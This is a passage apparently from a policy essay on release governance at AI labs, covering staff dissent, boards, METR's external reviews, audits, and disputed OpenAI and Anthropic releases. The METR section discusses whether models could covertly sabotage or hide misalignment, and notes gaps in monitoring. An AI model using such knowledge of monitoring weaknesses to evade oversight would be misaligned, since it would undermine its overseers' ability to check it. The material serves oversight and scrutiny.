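As a last resort, an employee can resign. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic the same month.

A resignation can carry weight because it requires a sacrifice, and the threat of one may persuade executives to listen. But the economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the people who care most about quality can easily leave, an organisation may lose its most effective critics. AI labs are likely to have this problem because their researchers have many other job offers.

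Departures can also make a lab's staff look more confident than they are. If the five people who initially gave worrying answers in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey had resigned, a repeat survey of the other 11 could have been unanimous without anyone changing their mind.

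## Boards, trusts and outside reviewers

An employee who resigns over a release can no longer object from inside the company, but people outside management may still question the decision. At OpenAI these are mainly board members. At Anthropic they also include the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside reviewers such as METR. Executives have less power over these overseers' careers than over an employee's, but the overseers get most of their information about a model from the company whose judgement they are checking.

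### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it can ask for more information or a delay. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't require the committee's approval for a release, so a release goes ahead unless the committee intervenes.

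The board can also reverse a decision after executives have made it, though the effect depends on the type of release. If customers use a model through OpenAI's servers, the company can switch it off within hours. But when OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, anyone could download a copy. No later vote could have recalled those copies, so directors have to object to a release like that before it happens.

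The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed, with conditions, not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Under those conditions, the committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The committee can require more safeguards or halt a release even when the model is within the company's risk thresholds. It can therefore act on an objection that executives followed the rules but made a bad decision, a type of objection that OpenAI's dissent channel handles poorly.

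Kolter does not sit on the for-profit company's board, though he can attend its meetings. Almost all the foundation's other directors sat on both boards when the arrangement began, so the committee's independence from the business depends a lot on him. To oversee safety, the directors also need accurate information, and Helen Toner, a former director, has said that Altman misinformed the board about safety processes.

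### Anthropic's board and trust

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in Anthropic. The company gave the trust the power to choose a growing number of its directors, and eventually a majority. Trustees who think the executives take too many risks can appoint directors who will challenge them, but appointing directors takes too long to affect a launch planned for next week.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust some powers it can use more quickly. The trustees now receive regular briefings on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses. They can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report or any part of it, in public or in private. They must also approve the reviewers, whom Anthropic chooses after consulting the board. The briefings make the other powers more useful, because a trustee who first learns about a model from the finished Risk Report won't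 know which parts to question.

Unless the trust requests it, outside review is compulsory only if a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over its threshold for automated AI research, and the report's redactions leave outsiders unable to judge the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the RSO, the board and the trust can each decide that the redactions are that serious. But if executives conclude that no model has crossed the threshold, the review that might have found them wrong is not compulsory. The trust's right to request a review is the main protection against this.

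Anthropic's board and trust must approve a Risk Report if an argument about competitors plays a major role in the case for going ahead. If Anthropic also thinks that the risk from the whole industry is high, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors' and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The approval rule is weakened because Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a "major" role.

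Executives don't need that argument while they rate the risk from their own models as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the 186-page document, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and that none of its ratings was above "low". At a higher rating, executives would probably have to argue either that the benefits justified the risk or that competitors made the extra risk small, and the second argument would require approval from the board and the trust. This gives executives a reason to keep the ratings low, so it is important that someone else checks them.

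None of these rules depends on who owns Anthropic's shares, so the company's stock market listing in November 2026 did not in itself change them. The trust's power to choose directors, however, comes from the company's charter and a special class of shares. Anthropic explained in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The listing brought in new shareholders, and the terms that now bind them are in the charter and the prospectus. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had filed the prospectus by late October. The listing could also affect how directors behave, because a director who votes to delay a model may now see the share price fall the same day.

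### METR's review of October 2026

On 20 October 2026 METR published a review by Jurkovic and colleagues of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. They examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals of their own. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which included examples Anthropic had withheld from the public, and called their review "relatively lightweight".

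Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they didn't accept much of its argument. The Anthropic report claimed that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent many of the possible harms. Jurkovic and colleagues based their view mainly on the models' limited abilities. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and they found the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence.

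A company that accepts this view should treat the low rating as temporary. A more capable successor trained in the same way may also be safe if the current model is safe because it is well aligned, but if the model is safe because it isn't good enough at sabotage, every improvement removes some of the protection. An executive who read only the overall rating could approve the next model based on an argument that no longer applied to it.

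Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Someone with that doubt can agree with a report's conclusion and still find the report unconvincing. In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the company would publish a reassuring report 95% of the time when the risk is low. If the company would also publish one 60% of the time when the risk is high, a reassuring report lowers the reader's estimate only to 6.6%. If it would publish one only 5% of the time when the risk is high, the estimate falls to 0.6%.

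After seeing examples withheld from the public, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who had read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. Companies have good reasons to hide some details of their monitoring, since describing its gaps could help an attacker, but they can usually admit that a safeguard is weak without explaining how to defeat it.

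Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact the review, which is to its credit because the review was unflattering and came out while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all of its conclusions. Acting on the criticism is harder than allowing its publication, and the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't require Anthropic to answer a reviewer's objections. The next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, has to describe noteworthy changes to safeguards, so readers should be able to tell whether Anthropic has strengthened its monitoring by then.

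Earlier reviews did lead to revisions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public version to be updated to match the second. But Opus 4.6 was already in use, so the revisions improved the explanation of a decision Anthropic had already made.

### Reviews that arrive after release

METR has mostly reviewed models that people were already using. In 2025, METR published its review of the pilot sabotage report on the same day as the report itself, but Claude Opus 4 had been available for five months. METR's later reviews came out well after the reports:

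| Anthropic's report | METR's review | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (version of 11 February 2026) | METR, 12 March | 29 days |
| February Risk Report, on automated research | METR, 8 May | More than two months |
| August Risk Report (14 August), on misalignment | Jurkovic and colleagues, 20 October | 67 days |
| August Risk Report, on automated research | METR, 5 November | 83 days |

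The Responsible Scaling Policy sets a target of 30 days for a full external review. Reviewers should receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having the whole review finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may require this later. That order would be much better, because directors could read the criticism before deciding whether to object. It still wouldn't stop a release made between two Risk Reports.

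Outsiders can review a model earlier, but they then have less time and less evidence. For its summary of a pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. The summary covered only the model's ability to do AI research. It appeared in Anthropic's system card. Anthropic could edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

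In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued that periodic reviews of a whole company looked more promising than reviews of each model at release. A periodic review can cover internal use, which often starts before release and may carry much of the risk. It can also examine practices, such as monitoring, that protect against many models at once. But a company could receive a critical review in October and release a new model in November without fixing anything.

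A lab could combine periodic and pre-release reviews by having the periodic reviewers list the problems that must be fixed before the next major release. Reviewers who already knew the company would then need only a few days before that release to check the fixes and examine what had changed in the new model. They wouldn't need a veto, and the company could let the chief executive release the model over an unresolved objection as long as she first told the board why in writing.

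### Access and redactions

On 15 October 2026, five days before METR published the misalignment review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants to close the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know.

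According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

This access showed that Anthropic was less certain in private than in public. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's private central estimate was a speedup factor of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been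 more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but it made Anthropic seem further from the threshold than it was.

Anthropic's redactions still keep most readers from checking METR's conclusions. However, METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are valuable because readers at least know roughly what is missing.

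The British Parliament's business committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in November. Replying on 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the unredacted report. She said that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since a description of how a lab doubled the speed of its research would be useful to its competitors. But White accepted that withholding the information "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and Parliament has to decide how far to trust METR without seeing the redacted evidence.

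### Conflicts of interest

Under Anthropic's policy, an organisation that carries out a full external review of a Risk Report may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the same applies to the individual reviewers and anyone above them in the organisation. These people also may not have a family member, romantic partner or housemate at the company. The policy warns against using reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

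Outside reviewers are allowed to have friends at AI companies and to share offices with their employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that if the staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as financial auditors, METR as a whole would probably have to withdraw.

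METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free tokens, the units companies use to charge for their models. Gyges considers these worth millions of dollars. METR used the tokens for its autumn assessment mostly to analyse data, which makes them more like a tool for the job than a fee. Free tokens for METR's other research would be a more serious problem, because METR would lose support for its own work if it fell out with the company. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. That money passed through another organisation, and Gyges admits to having no proof that it was intended for METR at that point.

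Gyges's most damaging objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. In September, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors, and they have legal authority. Even so, when the finance professor David Beim studied bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009, he found that supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks. METR's staff have less authority than those supervisors and as much reason to stay on good terms with the people they work with.

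METR's published reviews are some evidence against this worry, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to describe a client's evidence as far from adequate. But in the pilot and in its reviews of both 2026 Risk Reports, METR eventually agreed that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen to METR's access, or to its staff's friendships, if it concluded that a risk was too high and Anthropic disagreed.

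Other reviewers have different conflicts. Accenture has fewer social ties to AI researchers, but it has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to help businesses use Claude. It is too large to depend on that income, though the team that sells the service may care a great deal about it. The stock market listing creates a smaller problem for all reviewers. Millions of people may come to own Anthropic shares through pension and index funds, and a strict reading of the ban on financial interests would exclude them. Anthropic will have to decide which holdings count as a financial interest, and it should ask the trust to approve that decision, since the trust approves the reviewers.

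### What outsiders and insiders can each do

Outside reviewers can publicly call a company's argument weak without losing their jobs. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, full external reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. An employee who did the same might have to rely on whistleblower law for protection, and readers would struggle to tell whether she was right or just angry about something else.

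Outside reviewers can also compare companies. A tester at OpenAI may suspect that her company's monitoring is unusually weak, but she cannot see what Anthropic does. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents inside their own organisations.

Employees usually learn of a problem earlier than outside reviewers do, while there is still time to fix it before release. They also know things that nobody thinks to tell a reviewer. Suppose an engineer remembers that a monitoring system was off for a weekend while a new model was running. The incident may not appear in any report, and a reviewer who interviews fifteen people may never meet her. Employees can also press for a fix every week, while most reviewers move on after they publish.

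Labs could get more from both by letting employees talk to embedded reviewers in private, without asking a manager first. The engineer could mention the lost weekend without making a formal complaint, and the reviewer could check the logs and report the gap without identifying her. Under Anthropic's policy, employees who read the unredacted Risk Report can already object if they think the public version hides too much. If the board or the trust agrees, that meets one of the two conditions for a compulsory outside review.

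### Mandatory audits

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law in the US to require this. It deals with part of Gyges's objection, because a company can't opt out of a legally required audit the way it can end its arrangement with METR.

Yearly audits will come too late to settle many disagreements about a particular release. OpenAI announced that Astra might be at the Critical level and released it within four weeks, and an auditor might not have looked at that decision until months later. Auditors who check only whether a company followed its framework will catch a skipped test, but they will have nothing to report if executives read a critic's warning and approved the model anyway. The yearly outside check that Anthropic already commissions has this limit, because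 it covers procedure and doesn't assess whether the decisions were good.

Audits also work badly if the company chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in a two-year experiment, published in 2013, with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant hired its own auditor to measure its pollution, and auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

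The auditors in Gujarat measured smoke, and a second team could repeat their measurements. An auditor of an AI lab would often have to judge an argument, and two honest experts might reach different conclusions. Random assignment would also be difficult while so few organisations have the skills for the work. But even with only three or four qualified auditors, it would be possible to pay them from a central fund and to get a second opinion on a sample of their findings. Illinois has until 2028 to decide whether to adopt either measure.

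## Releases where internal review was bypassed, rushed or overruled

Reviewers, directors and auditors can protect the public from a bad release only if they get the model in time and someone listens to their conclusions. Four disputes at OpenAI and one about Anthropic suggest how this can fail. A company may release a model before reviewers have seen it, or give them too little time. Executives may hear an objection and go ahead anyway, or the company may read a rule so narrowly that it doesn't apply to the release.

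Some of the evidence is sworn testimony, some comes from the companies themselves, and some comes from anonymous employees whose accounts readers can't check.

| Dispute | Where the process may have failed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Users got the model before reviewers had approved it | Sworn testimony and press reports |
| Altman's statements about reviews of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, 2022–2023 | Directors and an executive got wrong information about the reviews | Sworn testimony, some of it second-hand |
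| Safety tests of GPT-4o, 2024 | Testers had too little time | Anonymous reporting, partly confirmed by OpenAI |
| Sexual content in ChatGPT, 2025–2026 | Executives pressed on despite objections | Anonymous reporting, and public statements from both sides |
| Anthropic's risk discussion of Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic may have read its rule narrowly | Anthropic's own documents |

### GPT-4 in India

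In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. That year, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, described the test under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not consider the model a huge risk, but objected that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". She also said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI handled safety better than Musk's own company, xAI.

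Campbell has a good argument. One purpose of a review is to find out whether the risk is low, so a team that skips the review because it feels sure of the answer will miss the dangers it hasn't thought of. Skipping the review of a harmless model also teaches staff that reviews are optional.

OpenAI reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. If so, the DSB's weakness was that one partner could give users access to the model without the other's agreement. Microsoft at first denied that the test had happened. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote in a letter to Altman that Microsoft reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee's whistleblowing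 report and press scrutiny.

OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. Altman did not mention it in a long series of briefings, according to the *New Yorker* account quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. As the director Tasha McCauley left the meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that it was "kind of completely ignored".

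The directors fired Altman in November 2023. McCauley confirmed under oath that one reason was Altman's failure to tell them about the India test, according to Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Altman had also not told them in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, another director, testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. A third director, Shivon Zilis, said the entire board had voiced "extreme concern", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

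### What Altman said about the reviews

A director who hears that reviewers have approved a model has little reason to ask more questions. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey.

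McCauley testified that Altman's statement about the three enhancements was another factor in his firing. Her answer is good evidence that the directors believed he had misled them. It is weaker evidence of what the DSB had approved, because Musk's lawyer described the incident in his question and she agreed that it was a factor. The claim that the DSB had approved one of the three comes from Hagey's reporting, which relied on insiders. The DSB's records could show how many it approved.

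The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, was about whether it needed DSB review at all. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports the testimony of Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the dispute. She said Altman had told her that the legal department did not think the model needed the review, and she answered "No" when asked whether he had told her the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's, and to be safe she made sure the model went through the DSB.

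This is the clearest example among the disputes described here of an objection that changed how a company handled a release. Murati knew whom to ask, and she was senior enough to insist on a review. A tester several levels below her might have taken the chief executive's word for it. OpenAI could have made the claim that the model was exempt easier to check by requiring lawyers to record each exemption, and the reasons for it, where testers can read them.

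The story became less reliable as other people passed it on. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was then its chief scientist and a director, included it in a 52-page memo to the independent directors, in a section accusing Altman of lying to Murati. He testified in October 2025 that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, Sutskever said he had thought he knew at the time but now realised he didn't, and that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" from the experience.

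At the trial, Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that the lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits paid by Musk's side, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is not evidence for the lawyer's claim, which conflicts with Murati's testimony. Her account is more reliable because she sent the model for review herself.

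The directors could have checked the central claim in one conversation with Kwon. Sutskever suggested several people in his memo for them to talk to, but he did not know whether they had done so. He thought they had rushed the process because they were inexperienced. A complaint about a skipped review is often easier to verify than one about a model's abilities, so a board that hears of a skipped review should first talk to whoever made the decision.

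After Altman returned, OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the firing. The firm found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. This is compatible with the testimony of Murati, who called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and also criticised the way the directors had fired him. But honesty about the review process matters for safety even when the model is harmless, because directors can't make good use of a power to reverse a release if they have wrong information about it.

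Some of these witnesses have interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever have both founded companies since leaving OpenAI, and Murati's competes directly with it. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission as a nonprofit, so the outcome doesn't settle who was right about the reviews.

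A DSB review was not necessarily thorough. Toner testified that the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which suggests they were not very rigorous at first.

### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The framework, published five months earlier, included tests for catastrophic risks such as helping someone make biological weapons.

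Members of OpenAI's safety team objected that they had too little time to test GPT-4 Omni. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three anonymous sources told the *Washington Post* that staff had felt pressure to speed up the tests to meet the launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The testers finished in a single week. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

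The fixed launch date limited what the tests could achieve more than the party invitation did. Suppose the basic tests take four days and leave some doubt about whether the model could help someone make a toxin, and biologists would need three weeks to resolve it. A team with a month can run the study, but if the launch is three days away, the testers must either ask executives to postpone it because of a doubt or drop the matter. OpenAI's framework provided for this kind of follow-up. The Sun Journal explains that the framework called for human evaluators, including biologists with doctorates, and outside auditors if the risks seemed high enough.

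The staff who complained mostly expected GPT-4o to pass, but were dismayed that OpenAI seemed to be treating its new procedure as an afterthought. They were probably right to expect a pass, since the system card OpenAI published that August rated the model's overall risk as Medium, the highest level the framework allowed for release. But the card came out three months after the launch, so outsiders could not use it to question the tests beforehand.

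OpenAI said publicly that the GPT-4o launch "didn't cut corners" on safety, although a spokesperson acknowledged that it had been stressful for the safety team, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. In Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, an unnamed member of the preparedness team says the company had squeezed the tests to meet the launch date and was "rethinking our whole way of doing it". The claim that the schedule was compressed is well supported, since both a company representative and the critics describe it, but whether this made the tests worse remains disputed.

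OpenAI also wrote, in a statement for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before its release. This is compatible with one week of catastrophic-risk tests, because the two kinds of testing serve different purposes. Getting a harmful answer in Portuguese from an early version reveals a real problem, but it doesn't measure how much the final version could help someone build a weapon.

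The argument about time came up again a year later, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair". A lab can automate much of its testing, so faster testing is not necessarily worse, but it becomes a problem when the schedule leaves no time to investigate a surprising result. A lab could avoid this by announcing a launch date only after its testers have finished, or by treating the date as provisional until then.

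### Sexual content in ChatGPT

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would allow erotic content in ChatGPT for adults. When people criticised the decision, Sam Altman replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president for product policy, had opposed "adult mode" internally, sources told the *Wall Street Journal*. According to the newsletter Artificial Intelligence Newswire, she was reportedly concerned that users might form unhealthy attachments to AI characters, and that the company might fail to keep minors out or to reliably block child exploitation material. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* reports that some other staff also objected, as did members of an advisory council on well-being and AI.

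Altman's reply does not answer most of these concerns. Whether adults should be free to use ChatGPT for erotica is a question of values, but OpenAI could test whether an age check will keep children out, for example by measuring how many accounts known to belong to teenagers the check classifies as adult. Someone could agree with Altman about adults and still want to delay the feature until the error rate was low enough.

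It was also unclear which procedure should settle the dispute. The Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths, so it did not require the Safety Advisory Group to review erotica. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI had promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, but that promise did not clearly cover decisions about what a product should offer. The objectors therefore had to persuade executives directly, after the chief executive had defended the plan in public. Reversing the plan by then would have been embarrassing, which is a good reason to have the internal argument before the announcement.

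OpenAI fired Beiermeister in early January 2026, citing sexual discrimination. She called the allegation "absolutely false", Newser reports, and the company denied firing her over any concern she had raised. These statements are on the record, but the account of her objections comes from anonymous sources. An outsider can't judge from this evidence why she was fired.

OpenAI was still preparing the feature when the *Journal* reported the dismissal, so the objections had not persuaded executives to abandon it, though they may have affected its safeguards or timing. Even if the dismissal had nothing to do with Beiermeister's views, colleagues who knew about them may have wondered whether they were the reason, and that can be enough to keep people quiet. Before dismissing a known objector for another reason, a company could ask someone outside management to review the evidence, which would protect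 both the company and the employee.

### Mythos Preview and the meaning of "public"

The complaint about Claude Mythos Preview came from outside Anthropic and concerns when the company published its risk analysis, not whether it should have released the model. This complaint is easier to examine than the OpenAI disputes because the rule and most of the relevant dates are public.

Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. That version required the company to publish a discussion of how a new model changed the analysis in its latest Risk Report in two situations:

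- when it publicly deployed a model that it judged significantly more capable than those in the report;
- within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

Anthropic published its risk discussion, the Alignment Risk Update, on 7 April, the day it announced the model and 42 days after internal use began. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, concluded that Anthropic had probably broken the rule on public deployment and might have broken the one on internal use.

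The case about public deployment depends on who already had the model. Anthropic never opened Mythos Preview to the general public. On 7 April it announced that partners including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with more than 40 other organisations, would use it for security work. It also disclosed that many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The author could find no principled definition of "public" that includes the 40 organisations but excludes the earlier partners. If the early access counted as public deployment, the discussion was weeks late.

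One commenter defended Anthropic by arguing that a model is publicly deployed when a member of the public can use it, and that no member of the public could use Mythos Preview, so the rule did not yet apply and Anthropic had published its discussion early. But Anthropic's system card cites the rule in explaining why the company published the discussion, which suggests that Anthropic thought the rule did apply. The commenter suggested that this passage might have come from an older card, or from a draft written when the company still planned a general release. Another commenter replied that Anthropic should not get the benefit of the doubt, because it had a pattern of implying a commitment and then retreating to a narrower reading when people complained.

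The 30-day rule is harder to apply because it is unclear whether the extra risk was "significant". Anthropic rated the risk of harmful autonomous action by the model as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The author asked Claude Opus 4.6, which answered that the rule had probably applied, but the author was less sure. The rule also set no deadline for deciding whether a model was covered. A company could use a model internally for 100 days, then decide that it posed significant extra risks, and still have 30 days to publish. This gap matters because, as the post notes, Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky Mythos Preview was when it first deployed it internally.

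The author proposed defining "public deployment" clearly enough for disinterested readers to agree on each case, and requiring Anthropic to decide whether a model is covered before staff start using it. The author doubted that the late publication had much effect on catastrophic risk, but saw it as a sign of how well the company could follow a checklist. That assessment seems fair. The complaint about the early partners is plausible but not conclusive. Either way, the policy should have made clear to staff what they had to publish before they gave the first partner access.

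Other labs have relied on similar distinctions. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model". Obsolete points out that OpenAI had also released Deep Research, a web search tool, weeks before publishing its safety report, even though that report called it a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and *Fortune* reported that this violated commitments it had made to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. Google described the release as experimental and published a report later in April.

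A company that publishes no report may still have run the tests, and its staff may not have objected. But whether a company has to explain itself can depend on how words such as "frontier", "experimental" and "public" are defined, and the company usually defines them. When staff disagree about whether a model is covered, it would help for the company to treat it as covered unless someone outside the product team signs a written exemption before release. If the report turns out to be unnecessary, the company will have done little extra work to publish a few pages.

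### Why the public record is lopsided

Objections are more likely to become public when a lab overrules them, so these disputes don't show that labs usually ignore objections. Angry people are more likely to talk to reporters, and lawyers look for messages that make the other side look bad. Nobody has much reason to leak that an executive accepted an objection and postponed a launch by a week.

Suppose staff object to 40 of a lab's releases, and executives accept 30 of the objections and overrule 10. If five of the overruled objections and one of the accepted ones become public, outsiders might conclude that executives overrule 83% of objections, because they overruled five of the six that outsiders know about. The true figure is 25%.

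Murati insisted on a review of GPT-4 Turbo, and it went ahead. Such successes normally stay hidden. The public learned about this one because the directors had fired Altman and Musk had sued, and the testimony came up as evidence of Altman's dishonesty. Companies publicise some of their caution, as OpenAI did with Astra, but they choose which delays to announce and rarely reveal who asked for them.

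Other failures may go unrecorded because nobody notices them. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were very siloed, and that even from inside it was hard to know which promises the company had made, whether it had kept them and who was responsible. Employees who don't know a test is due can't object when the company skips it. The public record may therefore exaggerate how often executives overrule objections and understate how often companies skip reviews entirely.

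These cases are an even worse basis for comparing companies. OpenAI appears most often partly because a co-founder sued it and many of its former staff have spoken publicly. Campbell thought OpenAI handled safety better than xAI, yet outsiders know far more about OpenAI's internal disputes than about xAI's.

An auditor could get a fairer picture by choosing 20 of a lab's releases at random, including minor updates, and asking the people who worked on each one whether anyone had objected, to whom, and what changed as a result. Accepted objections would be as likely to come to light as overruled ones. The auditor could also compare the reviews each release received with those it should have had, which might uncover skipped steps that no employee had noticed.

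## When disagreement improves a decision and when it stalls one

Labs reveal so few of their internal disputes that outsiders can't tell whether releases go better when staff disagree. Research on thousands of teams outside AI labs has found that, on average, teams that disagree more do slightly worse or about the same, but the results vary widely. Disagreement seems to help most when it brings out facts that decision-makers didn't have.

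### Do teams that argue do worse?

Around 2000, management textbooks taught that personal conflict hurts a team but that disagreement about the work can help it. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) tested this in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, which combined 30 studies. In most of them, team members reported how often they disagreed about the work and how much friction or anger there was, and researchers compared the answers with a measure of the team's performance. Contrary to the textbooks, teams that disagreed more about the work tended to perform worse. The average correlation was −0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in performance.

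Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn published a larger analysis of 116 studies and 8,880 groups in 2012, which is also a chapter of de Wit's 2013 thesis, *The paradox of intragroup conflict*. This time the average for disagreement about the work was almost exactly zero. Yuan, Yin and Sun later expanded the evidence to 268 samples in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* and found a small negative average.

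| Analysis | Evidence | Disagreement about the work | Personal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
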